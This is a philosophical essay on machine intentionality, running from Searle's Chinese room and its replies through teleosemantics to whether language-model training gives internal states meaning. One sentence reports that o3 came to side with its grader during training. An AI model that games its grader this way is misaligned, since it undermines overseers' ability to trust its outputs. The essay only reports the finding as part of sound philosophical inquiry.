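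Suppose Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are a script about restaurants, a story and some questions, and the symbols he passes back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. He understands these well enough to know that a man in one of them didn't eat his hamburger, but he doesn't know that the Chinese story mentions a hamburger at all. Yet when he follows the rules, he does everything a computer does when it runs them as a program. Searle argued that if running the program doesn't give him an understanding of Chinese, it doesn't give a computer one either.

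Four years later he put the wider argument in the form of premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. Their rules pick out symbols by shape, without regard to meaning.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Form by itself is neither the same thing as content nor enough to produce it.

Therefore programs by themselves are not enough to produce minds.

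The Chinese room is the evidence for the third premise. The thought experiment doesn't depend on Schank's methods or on anyone having written the rules by hand. A language model runs by doing arithmetic on its weights, and a patient person could do the same arithmetic without knowing what it was for.

Most philosophers agree with Searle about the room. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67% said that the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18% said that it does. But these figures don't measure support for Searle's conclusion about computers. Jerry Fodor and Paul and Patricia Churchland, among his best-known critics, also denied that the room understands, but they thought that a different kind of machine could.

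### What brains do that programs don't

Searle holds that brains cause intentionality. He argues that a person understands English because her biological structure can produce perception, understanding and action. He compares intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, or a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

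Searle allows that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains are made of different stuff. He regards this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But any such material would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

Searle doesn't say which powers these are. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that what we do understand about how the brain supports the mind concerns the information its cells carry, and that their biochemistry matters only because it lets them carry it. The comparison with milk also assumes what Searle needs to prove. An artificial heart contains no muscle, but it really pumps blood. David Chalmers proposed a general rule that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organized. Being milk also depends on chemistry, so simulated milk isn't milk. Searle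 and the functionalists disagree about whether understanding depends only on organization.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the objection that if a system without understanding could behave just like one with it, natural selection could not have favored understanding, since selection works through behavior. Searle could fairly answer that evolution produced hearts made of muscle even though a plastic pump can also move blood, and it might likewise have produced brains that understand even though something else could produce the same behavior.

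### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. The man plays the role of a computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese.

Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle added that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, a stomach might understand things too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

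Memorizing the rules reverses the case of Otto, whose notebook Clark and Chalmers counted as part of his memory. If an ability can survive moving information out of the head, any understanding the system had should survive moving the whole system into the head.

The best response, which David Cole developed, is that the man would still not understand Chinese, but this doesn't show that the program creates no understanding. Suppose people ask the room in Chinese how tall it is, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle or draw on his memories and opinions. He could also run a Korean program whose answers describe someone with a different life who knows no Chinese. If running these programs creates understanding, the one who understands is not Searle, even after he has memorized the rules. We would therefore expect Searle not to understand Chinese whether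 or not the program creates a mind.

Alan Turing had described a similar setup in 1948, a chess program he wrote in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. That person could beat an opponent in the next room without knowing that chess exists. We can't conclude from this that nobody and nothing is playing chess.

Cole's response shows a gap in Searle's argument, because Searle could fail to understand Chinese even if something else in the room understood it. But it gives no reason to believe the room contains a second mind. Searle complained that supporters of the systems reply simply insist that the system must understand, and his complaint is reasonable if they offer no further argument. They also have to explain what would make the system's symbols mean hamburgers rather than something else.

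### The robot reply

One explanation is that the room has never had any contact with hamburgers. Suppose we put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see a hamburger, pick one up and learn what people call it. Supporters of the robot reply think this machine could understand the word "hamburger".

Searle again imagines himself doing the computer's job, this time inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he sends out move its limbs, but he doesn't know this. He is still matching shapes according to rules, so he concludes that the camera and motors add no understanding.

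Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols in the robot's head is probably the wrong kind of causal link between the robot and the world, but that this doesn't show every link is wrong. The robot reply is also stronger when combined with Cole's response. The robot, asked in Chinese what it sees, may describe an old friend, while Searle, asked in English, will describe the walls of his room. If the robot rampages through Tokyo, Searle isn't guilty of the damage, since he neither saw the city nor decided to attack it. What Searle knows is therefore poor evidence about what the robot knows.

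Searle remarked that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" that there is more to cognition than manipulating formal symbols, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. Accepting this means accepting much of the argument from value and memory. Edelman and Freeman held that meaning arises when a creature acts on its surroundings and changes in response to the results. Proponents of the robot reply agree that a computer cut off from the world lacks something important, and that sensing and acting could supply it. The remaining disagreement is whether the robot also needs a value system and a memory shaped by it.

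The concession also sharpens the conflict between Searle and Edelman over the conscious artifact that Edelman hoped to build. A defender of the argument can side with Searle, but then value and memory play no part in excluding computers. Or she can side with Edelman and read the eighth premise as applying only to programs without suitable contact with the world. The second option fits the rest of the argument better, but it gives up any objection to robots as such.

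Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has long defended Searle's argument, offers a possible compromise. He thinks that a system's symbols need links to the world through senses and movement, but that a robot with such links could still lack the feeling of understanding. Consciousness is then a further requirement that neither the robot reply nor the value system was meant to meet.

### The brain simulator reply

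Another proposal is a program that reproduces, neuron by neuron, the firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story. Its supporters argue that the machine would understand the story too, because it would process information exactly as her brain does.

Searle found this an odd proposal from a believer in strong AI, because strong AI was supposed to let us understand the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man operating a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The man opens and closes valves according to the rules until the right answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The pipes would copy the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause intentional states.

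This answer relies directly on an intuition about plumbing, since the man's ignorance no longer does much to support it. The Churchlands argued that such intuitions are unreliable. They imagined someone waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is wrong because the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light. They also pointed out that no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English.

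To run a language model with 70 billion weights by hand, the man would need roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, a single token would take him more than 4,000 years. Intuitions about a man with a rule book may not apply at this scale. Still, the philosopher Tim Maudlin denied that slowness rules out thought. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, their speed would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. The man's slowness gives us a reason to distrust the intuition, but no reason to think that the pipes understand.

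Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, devised a case that is harder for Searle to answer. Suppose surgeons replace your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. You would keep talking as before, but if Searle is right, at some point you would stop meaning anything by what you say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Searle himself could operate the artificial cells by radio from the Chinese room.

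The gradual change doesn't prove that nothing is lost, since a man who loses his hairs one at a time does end up bald. But the loss would be strange, because the patient would never report it and it would make no difference to anything she did. Searle could accept this, because he thinks that someone can behave as if they understand without understanding. He would then have to deny that her sincere statement that she still understands is evidence that she does.

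Searle also considered a combination of all three replies, a robot that behaves like a person and has a simulated human brain in its head. He agreed that we would find it "irresistible" to credit this robot with intentionality if we knew nothing more about it, but he thought we would change our minds on learning that it ran a formal program. We credit dogs with intentional states, he said, because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of stuff like ours, and only the first of these reasons applies to the robot.

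### How a functionalist explains content

The replies so far concern where understanding might be, but a functionalist also has to explain why an internal state is about hamburgers or birds in particular. The usual explanation begins by questioning how much follows from Searle's first premise. A program printed on paper is a set of formal rules, but a computer running it is a physical machine in which some electrical states cause others. Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are purely formal, form isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends the computational theory of mind, added that a rule may identify a symbol by its shape even though the symbol also has a meaning that isn't part of the rule.

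Functionalists look for that meaning in two main kinds of causal connection. Suppose a robot counts kiwis in a New Zealand forest. When a kiwi appears in front of its camera, the robot enters a state, K, which leads it to infer that a bird is present, search the ground instead of the trees, and add one to its count. These connections to other states and to behavior are K's causal role. K is also connected to the outside world, because kiwis normally cause it.

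K's causal role helps explain why it functions as a thought about a flightless bird. But on a planet like Twin Earth, where a different species looked and behaved just like a kiwi, K would have the same role but be about the other species. K's link to the world can explain this difference, and many functionalists therefore combine it with causal role. On their view, K is about kiwis even if nobody ever reads the robot's records, and the robot doesn't have to know that K has a meaning.

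Rey sketched a fuller system of this kind, which would perceive its surroundings, draw conclusions from what it perceived, choose actions in light of its goals, and translate between a natural language and its own internal symbols. To explain its behavior, we would have to refer to the same sorts of states that explain a Chinese speaker's behavior. The man's rule book, by contrast, only connects questions to answers. So a functionalist can agree that the room doesn't understand, and say this is because the program Searle describes has the wrong internal organization.

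The theory's main difficulty also arose with the frog, the fly and the bee. A weka, another brown flightless bird, may sometimes set off K in poor light, and a certain pattern on the camera's sensor sets it off every time. Causes alone don't determine which of these K is about, though a history of selection or training might.

Searle rejected this approach to meaning. He came to hold that a state has original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. The Chinese room doesn't establish this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his later statements of its conclusion go beyond what the 1980 argument supports. If someone thinks that a dog's or a toddler's understanding depends on what it can do, and not on a feeling of understanding, Searle has given them no reason to add the requirement.

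### Robby and Sally

Anderson thinks that causal roles and links leave too much undetermined, and asks us to imagine a robot that meets every condition a functionalist could set but has no conscious experience. In the example, set in 2050, John supports 25 relatives and has spent the family fortune on a robot named Robby. Robby mines a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet with violent storms and strange gravity, using sensors designed for those conditions.

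When the market for C1 collapses, John sends Robby to another planet, which has a valuable solvent, C2. By luck, Robby's sensors respond to C2 much as they did to C1. Robby reports 4 kilograms of C1 about half a meter down exactly when there are 40 pounds of C2 at least 50 feet down. John buys a $3 translation module instead of reprogramming him, and installs it between Robby's language center and his voice, where it turns Robby's sentences into true statements about C2. A second module, behind the microphones, translates what other people say about C2 into sentences about C1.

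Whether Robby now wants to mine C2 depends on whether the modules are part of him. If they are, his words and actions fit together and are about C2. If they are devices attached from outside, he still has beliefs about C1, and John is deceiving him. Anderson calls this the composition problem. He argues that a functionalist has no principled way to decide which parts belong to Robby, and so no way to decide what Robby's states are about.

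He then tells the same story about a neighbor, Sally. Someone kidnaps her and takes her to an alien planet, where her senses malfunction so that she seems to be growing flowers at home. In fact she is mining C2, and two modules in her brain translate her words. It would be absurd to say that Sally now wants to mine. If she discovered the truth after 50 years, she could rightly say that she had thought she was growing plants and her kidnapper had wronged her. Anderson concludes that Sally's thoughts have definite content because she is a being whose suffering matters morally. He traces this moral status to her conscious experience, which Robby lacks.

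The story is a good objection to the view that behavior alone determines what someone's states are about. Anderson quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who wrote that creatures whose behavior is indistinguishable from ours must have intentional states. But most functionalists also consider internal processes. Sally's belief that she is growing flowers depends on her memories of gardens, and it would lead her to protest if she learned the truth. If Robby is as complex as Anderson allows, he too has records of the first planet and would revise them on learning where he was. A functionalist can use these facts to argue that both are mistaken and that the modules hide the mistake.

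It is also unclear how consciousness would settle the matter. Sally's experience is the same whether she is growing flowers or only seems to be. Presumably her past contact with real flowers connects her thoughts to them, and Robby had the same kind of contact with C1. Sally's consciousness explains why deceiving her is cruel, but that is a different question from what her beliefs are about.

Anderson's second point survives these objections. Suppose the functionalists are right and Robby has genuine intentions without consciousness. John must still decide whether to install the modules, and if he doesn't, 25 people may lose their home. Anderson doubts that frustrating Robby's intentions should carry much weight against that risk. If Anderson is right, proving that a machine has intentionality would not show that we owe it anything.

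### Rapaport on getting meaning from form

Most critics of Searle accept his third premise and argue that computers have more than form. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, denies the premise. In "Semantics as Syntax" (American Philosophical Association, *Philosophy and Computers*, 2017), he defines syntax broadly as the properties of a set of marks and the relations among them, and semantics as the relations between that set and the set of things the marks mean.

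Call the set of words S and the set of meanings T. The relation between the word "hamburger" and its meaning isn't a relation within S or within T. But we can join the two sets into a larger one:

U = S ∪ T

The word and its meaning are now both members of U, so the relation between them holds within a single set. By Rapaport's definition, this relation belongs to the syntax of U, so semantics is the syntax of a larger system.

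Rapaport applies this to minds by supposing that the meanings are inside the head too. When a person sees a hamburger, some of her neurons fire, and others fire in response to the word. The brain can connect the two because both are patterns of firing, and a computer could connect a word to a stored image in the same way. Searle objected that the image is just more symbols. Rapaport agrees, but replies that semantics works this way in people as well. His solution combines the robot reply, which adds the image, with the systems reply, which attributes understanding to the whole system.

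Rapaport also argues that explaining one set of symbols by another has to stop somewhere. He presents a system of strange marks in which, for example, F3(A, B) and A permit B. The system looks meaningless until he reveals that F3 stands for "if ... then", which makes this the rule for inferring B from "if A then B" and A. The explanation helps only readers who already understand "if ... then". They might understand it through something else, but in the end, he says, they have simply become used to working with some set of symbols.

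This is a good answer to the demand that every symbol get its meaning from an interpreter, which would never end for people either. But there is a difficulty over what T contains. If T contains images inside the computer, the word "hamburger" is connected to an image, and we still have to explain why the image is of hamburgers. If T contains hamburgers themselves, then U includes things outside the computer, and the program can't manipulate the relation between the word and the food. Searle could then accept the larger "syntax" and repeat that the program contains only part of it. Rapaport has shown how a system could connect its symbols to one another in a rich and useful way, but to connect them to the world he still needs the causal links that other functionalists appeal to.

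### Dennett's robot and the sleeping owner

All these positions assume that some states have meaning of their own, and they concern whether a computer's states could be among them. Dennett rejects the assumption. He begins by imagining someone who wants to see the 25th century and arranges to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation might end up in the path of a new freeway. So the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

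The robot has to find energy, notice danger and make its own plans, because its owner won't be awake to help. It may have to bargain with other robots that have sleepers of their own. It will set itself goals that its owner never thought of, and some may take a century. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

Anyone who thinks that artifacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot's plans get their meaning from its owner's purposes. Dennett replies that we are in the same position. Richard Dawkins described animals as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived because it exists to protect its owner, ours is derived because we exist to protect our genes. But genes don't think about anything, so Dennett concludes that neither our intentionality nor the robot's comes from any original intentionality.

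Dennett offers the intentional stance in its place. To predict a chess computer's next move, we could in principle calculate what its circuits will do, or study its program. It is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move. Dennett holds that when this strategy works reliably, the computer has beliefs and desires in the only sense in which anything has them. He applies this to people too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

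In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that he was dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed his point about survival machines, because the biology behind it is uncontroversial. But they could accept the biology and still reject his conclusion. A map gets its meaning from people who already mean something by it. Natural selection has no meanings to pass on, so it can't give our states meaning the way we give a map meaning. It may have produced creatures whose states have meaning in their own right.

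Dennett's comparison does succeed against the simpler view that a machine's intentionality must be derived because somebody built it for a purpose. In 2200 the robot may be looking for a power station that didn't exist when its owner fell asleep. The owner has never thought about that power station, so the robot's state can't get its subject from one of the owner's thoughts.

Critics think Dennett gives up too much. On his view, there may be no fact about what someone believes beyond the interpretations that best predict her behavior, and when two interpretations do equally well, neither is the right one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued that a stranger's word might translate equally well as "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Most of us feel sure that we mean one and not the other. Anderson adds that the intentional stance can distinguish real believers from other systems only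 by reference to our practical interests. Searle thought this was reason enough to reject it. He took the difference between people and thermostats as a fact that any theory of mind has to explain, and thought that if a theory implies that thermostats literally have beliefs, that implication refutes it.

Dennett can say that a thermostat is at the bottom of a scale, since we learn almost nothing by treating it as a believer that we couldn't learn from its wiring. This answers the complaint that he makes all machines equal, but not the complaint that he makes belief depend on usefulness to an interpreter. A person alone on an island seems to have beliefs about the tide even if nobody ever tries to predict what she does.

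### Whether a wall can run a program

In the 1990s Searle made a similar complaint about computation. He argued that being a computer isn't a physical property like mass, because somebody has to treat certain voltages as ones and zeros, and one could do the same with anything. He suggested that the molecules in a wall probably move in some pattern that matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. If so, the wall is running WordStar for anyone who interprets it that way. He concluded that computation can't explain the mind, because minds, unlike computation, exist whether or not anybody interprets them.

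Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland replied that a computer has to do more than pass through a matching series of states. Suppose a calculator adds 2 and 3 by going through three internal states, A, B and C. We can also label three successive arrangements of molecules in a wall A, B and C. But if someone had typed 2 and 4, the calculator would have gone through different states and displayed 6. Nothing we could have done to the wall would have made it do the same, and we can't work out from our labels what it would have done. The calculator's behavior fits the program for every sum somebody might have entered, because of how it works rather than how we interpret it.

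Haugeland added that a computer must be able to write its symbols and read them again reliably, which the wall can't do. Rey pointed out that Searle's other reason, that physics has no term for symbols, proves very little, because physics has no term for kidneys either and nobody infers that kidneys depend on an observer.

These replies defeat the claim that everything runs every program. Searle can still make the narrower point that the calculator's states stand for numbers only because people use them that way. People could use the same electrical changes to keep score in a game. This is the question of derived intentionality again, and facts about what the machine would have done with other inputs don't answer it.

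The later argument is also hard to reconcile with the Chinese room. In 1980 Searle reasoned that a computer has only formal symbols and therefore can't have meaning. But if the symbols exist only for an observer, the machine in itself has physical states that cause one another, as a brain does. The formality of programs would then not prevent a computer from having meaning. We would have to ask whether the machine's physical states stand in the right relations to one another and to the world, which is the question functionalists had been trying to answer.

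## Whether training can give a machine's states meaning of their own

The robot that counts kiwis has an internal state that kiwis normally trigger, but a weka in poor light triggers it too. Image-recognition networks have the same problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) asks why a state should represent a dog rather than a horse if a badly lit horse can also trigger it.

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what selection or training shaped it to do. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed an influential version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had young. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even in a heart that has stopped. Similarly, if the robot's state has the function of tracking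 kiwis, it keeps that function when a weka triggers it, so it misrepresents the weka as a kiwi.

Hearts have functions but aren't about anything, so the theory needs more than function to explain meaning. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains Millikan's answer with the honeybee dance. The dance sends other bees to nectar, and it works because its features correspond to where the nectar is. On Millikan's view, a device is about something when it does its job by means of a correspondence like this, whereas a heart pumps blood without one.

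### The frog and the pellet

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond strongly to small dark objects moving through its field of view. In a pond these objects are often flies, and the frog snaps at them, but it will also snap at a pellet in a laboratory.

According to teleosemantics, frogs have this response today because it fed their ancestors. A pellet doesn't feed a frog, so when a pellet sets off the state, the state misrepresents it. This would be true even of a frog that had only lived among pellets and never encountered a fly, because the state's function depends on what happened to the frog's ancestors, not on what usually causes the state now.

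But philosophers still disagree about what the state means. The candidates give different verdicts on what counts as an error:

| What the state might mean | A pellet passes | An edible beetle passes | A fly with no nourishment in it passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Fly" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| "Food" | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Small dark moving thing" | Right | Right | Right |

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't distinguish between them. Where nearly all small dark moving things are edible flies, a frog that catches one kind of thing catches the others too, and it has the same number of offspring however we describe its meals. Millikan replied that we should ask which property explains the frogs' success. Snapping at dark specks would have done their ancestors no good if the specks hadn't been food, and the tongue and stomach can only do their jobs when food is there.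 She concluded that the state means something like "food". Karen Neander looked instead at how the detector does its own job. It responds to size, darkness and movement but can't respond to nourishment, so she took the state to mean "small dark moving thing". On her view, responding to the pellet isn't an error, but the state would still be wrong if a damaged cell fired when nothing was there.

Both describe the frog's history correctly, and there may be no single right answer. A person who mistakes a pellet for a fly can pick it up, feel that it is metal and change her mind. If a frog has no other states that distinguish food from dark specks, it is unclear why its one signal should mean one rather than the other.

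### Dretske on learning one's own indicators

Fred Dretske thought that even a thermometer has some degree of intentionality, but in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he also wanted a state's meaning to help explain what the system does. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools and switches on the furnace. An engineer wired the strip to the furnace because its shape indicates the temperature, but what it indicates never had to matter to the thermostat itself. Dretske thought inherited wiring had a similar defect. Evolution explains why there are frogs whose detectors make them snap, but an individual frog would have the same wiring whatever its detector had indicated during its own life.

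Learning is different. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is toxic, and vomits. A state in the jay's brain already responded to orange and black wings but had no particular effect on what the jay ate. After the jay gets sick, that state makes it turn away from such butterflies. The state gained this control during the jay's lifetime because of what it indicated. On Dretske's account, it now has the function of indicating monarchs, and its meaning explains why the jay turns away. If the jay later refuses a harmless butterfly with the same markings, it has made a mistake, though, as with the frog, one can still ask whether the state means "monarch" or only "orange and black wings".

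Dretske's requirement is very close to Edelman's demand for selection by value. In both, a creature acts, something good or bad follows, and the result changes which internal responses control its behavior. NOMAD's block sorting would probably meet Dretske's requirement too, because the robot learned it from contact with the blocks. The robot's nervous system was a program, but the requirement does not rule that out.

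The two accounts differ over whether information exists before learning begins. Edelman denied that the world offers a creature ready-made information. Dretske thought that the jay's brain state already carried information about butterflies, and that learning gave this information a function. His account therefore provides a standard for whether the state itself is correct, which Edelman's lacks. If a value system strengthens a state because of what the state indicates, the state can be wrong even when the resulting action does no harm. A jay that refuses a harmless butterfly has misjudged it, even if the jay finds another meal a minute later.

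All these theories depend on history, so they imply that Swampman's states mean nothing when he first appears, which many philosophers count against them. Machines have no evolutionary history either, but on the account in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), learning alone can provide the history. It also doesn't matter that a language model's weights stop changing after training, because the jay's state would keep its function even if the jay never learned anything again.

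### From the dictionary to the vector

Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition will lead her only to more Chinese words, so she will never learn what any of them stand for. Harnad argued that the symbols in a conventional program are likewise connected only to other symbols. He proposed connecting them to sensory images and to learned detectors for the features that distinguish one category from another.

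Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models face a version of the problem even though these models work with vectors rather than symbols. They found that people use "grounding" in five senses. A word might be grounded in other words, in a database, in an understanding between speakers, in sights and movements, or in the thing it stands for. They think only the last of these, referential grounding, solves the problem. The others connect one representation to another without explaining what the second one is about, which was also the trouble with Rapaport's stored image of a hamburger.

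They support this with a thought experiment about a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Engineers train a network on the recordings of millions of people until it can predict the next few seconds of any recording. The network would connect the word "dog" to barking, fur and the movements of throwing a stick far better than a language model could. But like a language model, it would be trained only to predict data that people had produced by dealing with dogs. They conclude that adding senses or a body to a model neither guarantees referential grounding nor is necessary for it.

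The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models meet the first condition indirectly, through human writing, much as people can think about enriched uranium without having been near it.

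### Predicting text and getting things right

The history is harder to find. In the first stage of training, a model succeeds by giving a high probability to the next token in text that people wrote. If a forum post says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training makes "Sydney" more likely in that context, although the capital is Canberra. Grindrod adds that a model could learn to predict text in an artificial language whose words stood for nothing.

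Later training can introduce a different standard, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe for human feedback. People rank the model's answers to chosen prompts, including factual questions with one true answer, by criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions supply the score for reinforcement learning. If people rank true answers above false ones, an internal state that helps the model get a fact right will tend to gain influence because of the information it carries. According to teleosemantics, the state then has the function of carrying that information. A false answer can now be a failure even if it matches exactly what a forum post would have contained.

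Training that checks results directly, for example by running a program the model has written, can give the model's states functions tied to programs. It is less obvious how it could give them functions tied to rivers or cities.

Training on text prediction alone might sometimes be enough to give a machine's states meaning of their own. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a small network that learned only from written records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if one disc had been flipped, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Tracking the board evidently helped the network predict the next move, so training would tend to favor it. Othello is unusually simple, though, because its rules determine which moves can come next, and no rules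 that strict govern what people write about Australia. Later research also suggests that the network relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent picture of the board.

Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" such as training on feedback could determine whether a model has intentionality. He points out that nearly all of a model's impressive abilities come from the first stage of training. That was a reasonable description in 2024, but developers have since relied much more on later training. The objection also assumes that intentionality should accompany impressive performance. If teleosemantics is right, a frog's simple detector has content that a far more capable system with the wrong history would lack.

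### A state that tracks a city

Grindrod uses the example of the name "Birmingham", which could refer to the city in England or the one in Alabama. Suppose researchers find a feature in a language model that is active when the conversation is about the English city.

They might begin by checking whether the model's internal states for cities are arranged like the cities on a map. Coelho Mollo and Millière report a 2021 study in which researchers could predict cities' coordinates from language models' internal states better than chance, and more accurately with larger models. But such a match is easy to find, since with enough freedom one can pair the cities with almost any collection of points. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a serious possibility that models trained on text represent the world, but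 argues that a match isn't enough and that the model's success must also depend on it.

To test this, researchers could suppress the feature and see whether the model starts to get facts about Birmingham wrong while its other answers stay the same. They would then have to show why training had given the feature its influence. Suppose the model answers a question about Birmingham eight times, earning a reward of 1 for each true answer and 0 for each false one. Five of the answers draw on the feature, and four of those are true. The three that don't draw on it are false. The average reward is 0.5, but answers that draw on the feature average 0.8, so training strengthens its influence. The feature has the right kind of history if this happens because it led to true answers about the city, but not if the raters simply liked long answers and the feature happened to make answers longer.

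Suppose a user mentions that she lives in Birmingham, Alabama, and later asks what voltage her wall sockets supply. The model answers 230 volts, which is right for England, but American sockets supply about 120. Millière and Buckner describe a way to find the source of such a mistake, which they illustrate with singular and plural nouns. Researchers check which city the model's internal state indicates. If it indicates the English one, they shift the state toward the Alabama one without changing anything else. If the model now answers 120 volts, they have good evidence that it had represented the wrong city and that this caused the wrong answer. If the state indicated Alabama all along, the error has another cause, perhaps in what the model has learned about American sockets.

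These tests can't show that the feature is about the city rather than about what people say about it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but denies that anyone has solved the problem. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that after the first stage of training, a model's internal states represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them toward human beliefs instead of the world.

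Suppose a museum in Birmingham has closed, but the raters don't know this and reward answers that say it is open. The answer "open" is a mistake if the feature's function is to track the city, but correct if its function is to track what raters believe. In nearly all other cases the facts about the city and the raters' beliefs coincide, just as flies and small dark moving things coincide in a pond. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 came to side with its grader during training, which gives the worry some force because it suggests that reinforcement learning can favor attention to the grader over attention to the task.

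I don't think the objection is decisive. A pupil can learn geography from a teacher who only rewards what the teacher believes, and the pupil's beliefs are still about places. But the pupil can also visit the museum and find it closed, and training can include a similar check. If developers scored an agent on whether it managed to buy a ticket, an agent that wrongly treated the museum as open would fail whatever the raters thought, and training would begin to distinguish facts about the city from people's beliefs about it.

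Robots offer a clearer case. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of the robot's position and movements. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. This is much closer to Dretske's jay, and to NOMAD, than a chatbot's training is. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept. The Birmingham feature, for example, might track a grouping of places that is useful for earning reward but that nobody has named.

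### Words that mean something without a mind behind them

Grindrod thinks it is a mistake to start by looking for content inside a language model. He accepts that the model probably fails the tests for mental content, but argues that its words can have meaning anyway. Millikan's theory covers words as well as brain states. On her account, a word survives because using it benefits both speakers and hearers, and its stabilizing function is whatever keeps them both using it. People keep saying "Birmingham" because it helps them tell each other about Birmingham. Each new use inherits this function from earlier uses, regardless of what, if anything, is happening in the speaker's mind.

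On this view, a language model's use of "Birmingham" belongs to the same lineage as ours, because the model learned from a long record of people using the word for that purpose. An ant that traced the word in sand would be outside the lineage. Grindrod also wants to exclude a very simple program that picks each word based only on the word before it. He argues that such a program captures very little of why people use a word where they do, whereas a language model's training captures a great deal.

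A blog post, *LLMs and meaning (again)*, objects that good output doesn't show that a model's hidden states capture meanings, and takes models' strange errors as evidence that they don't. The tests on the Birmingham feature are one way to examine the hidden states themselves. A further difficulty for Grindrod is that the simple program's "Birmingham" also descends from human uses. If that lineage gives a word its meaning, it is hard to see why the depth of the program's analysis should matter.

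Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion using Gareth Evans's later work on names, which distinguishes a name's producers from its consumers. People who live in Birmingham are producers, because they deal with the city directly and can add to what others know about it. Someone who has only read about the city is a consumer, but she uses the name just as fully. Grindrod suggests that language models are only ever consumers.

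On Grindrod's account, a model's words can have meaning even if the model has no mental states. He regards this as an advantage, since the account can explain why the text makes sense without assuming the model has a mind. But for the same reason, the account can't refute the argument from value and memory, whose conclusion is about a computer's states. A defender of that argument can agree that the model writes meaningful English and still deny that anything in the model is about Birmingham.

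Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim contradicts the conclusion because it concerns internal states, although they decline to say whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that if Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim is true, a computer's states can be about things in their own right, and the argument from value and memory is mistaken on that point even if no computer understands anything. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that, conversely, a system could have the competence involved in understanding without having states directed at the world.

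### The person who copies hieroglyphs

Searle made potential consciousness a requirement for original intentionality. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (Krzanowski, 2025) argues that even actual consciousness wouldn't be enough. Krzanowski imagines a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. She is conscious and pursuing a goal, but the signs mean nothing to her. An Egyptologist could read the copy, and Krzanowski says its meaning then belongs to the reader.

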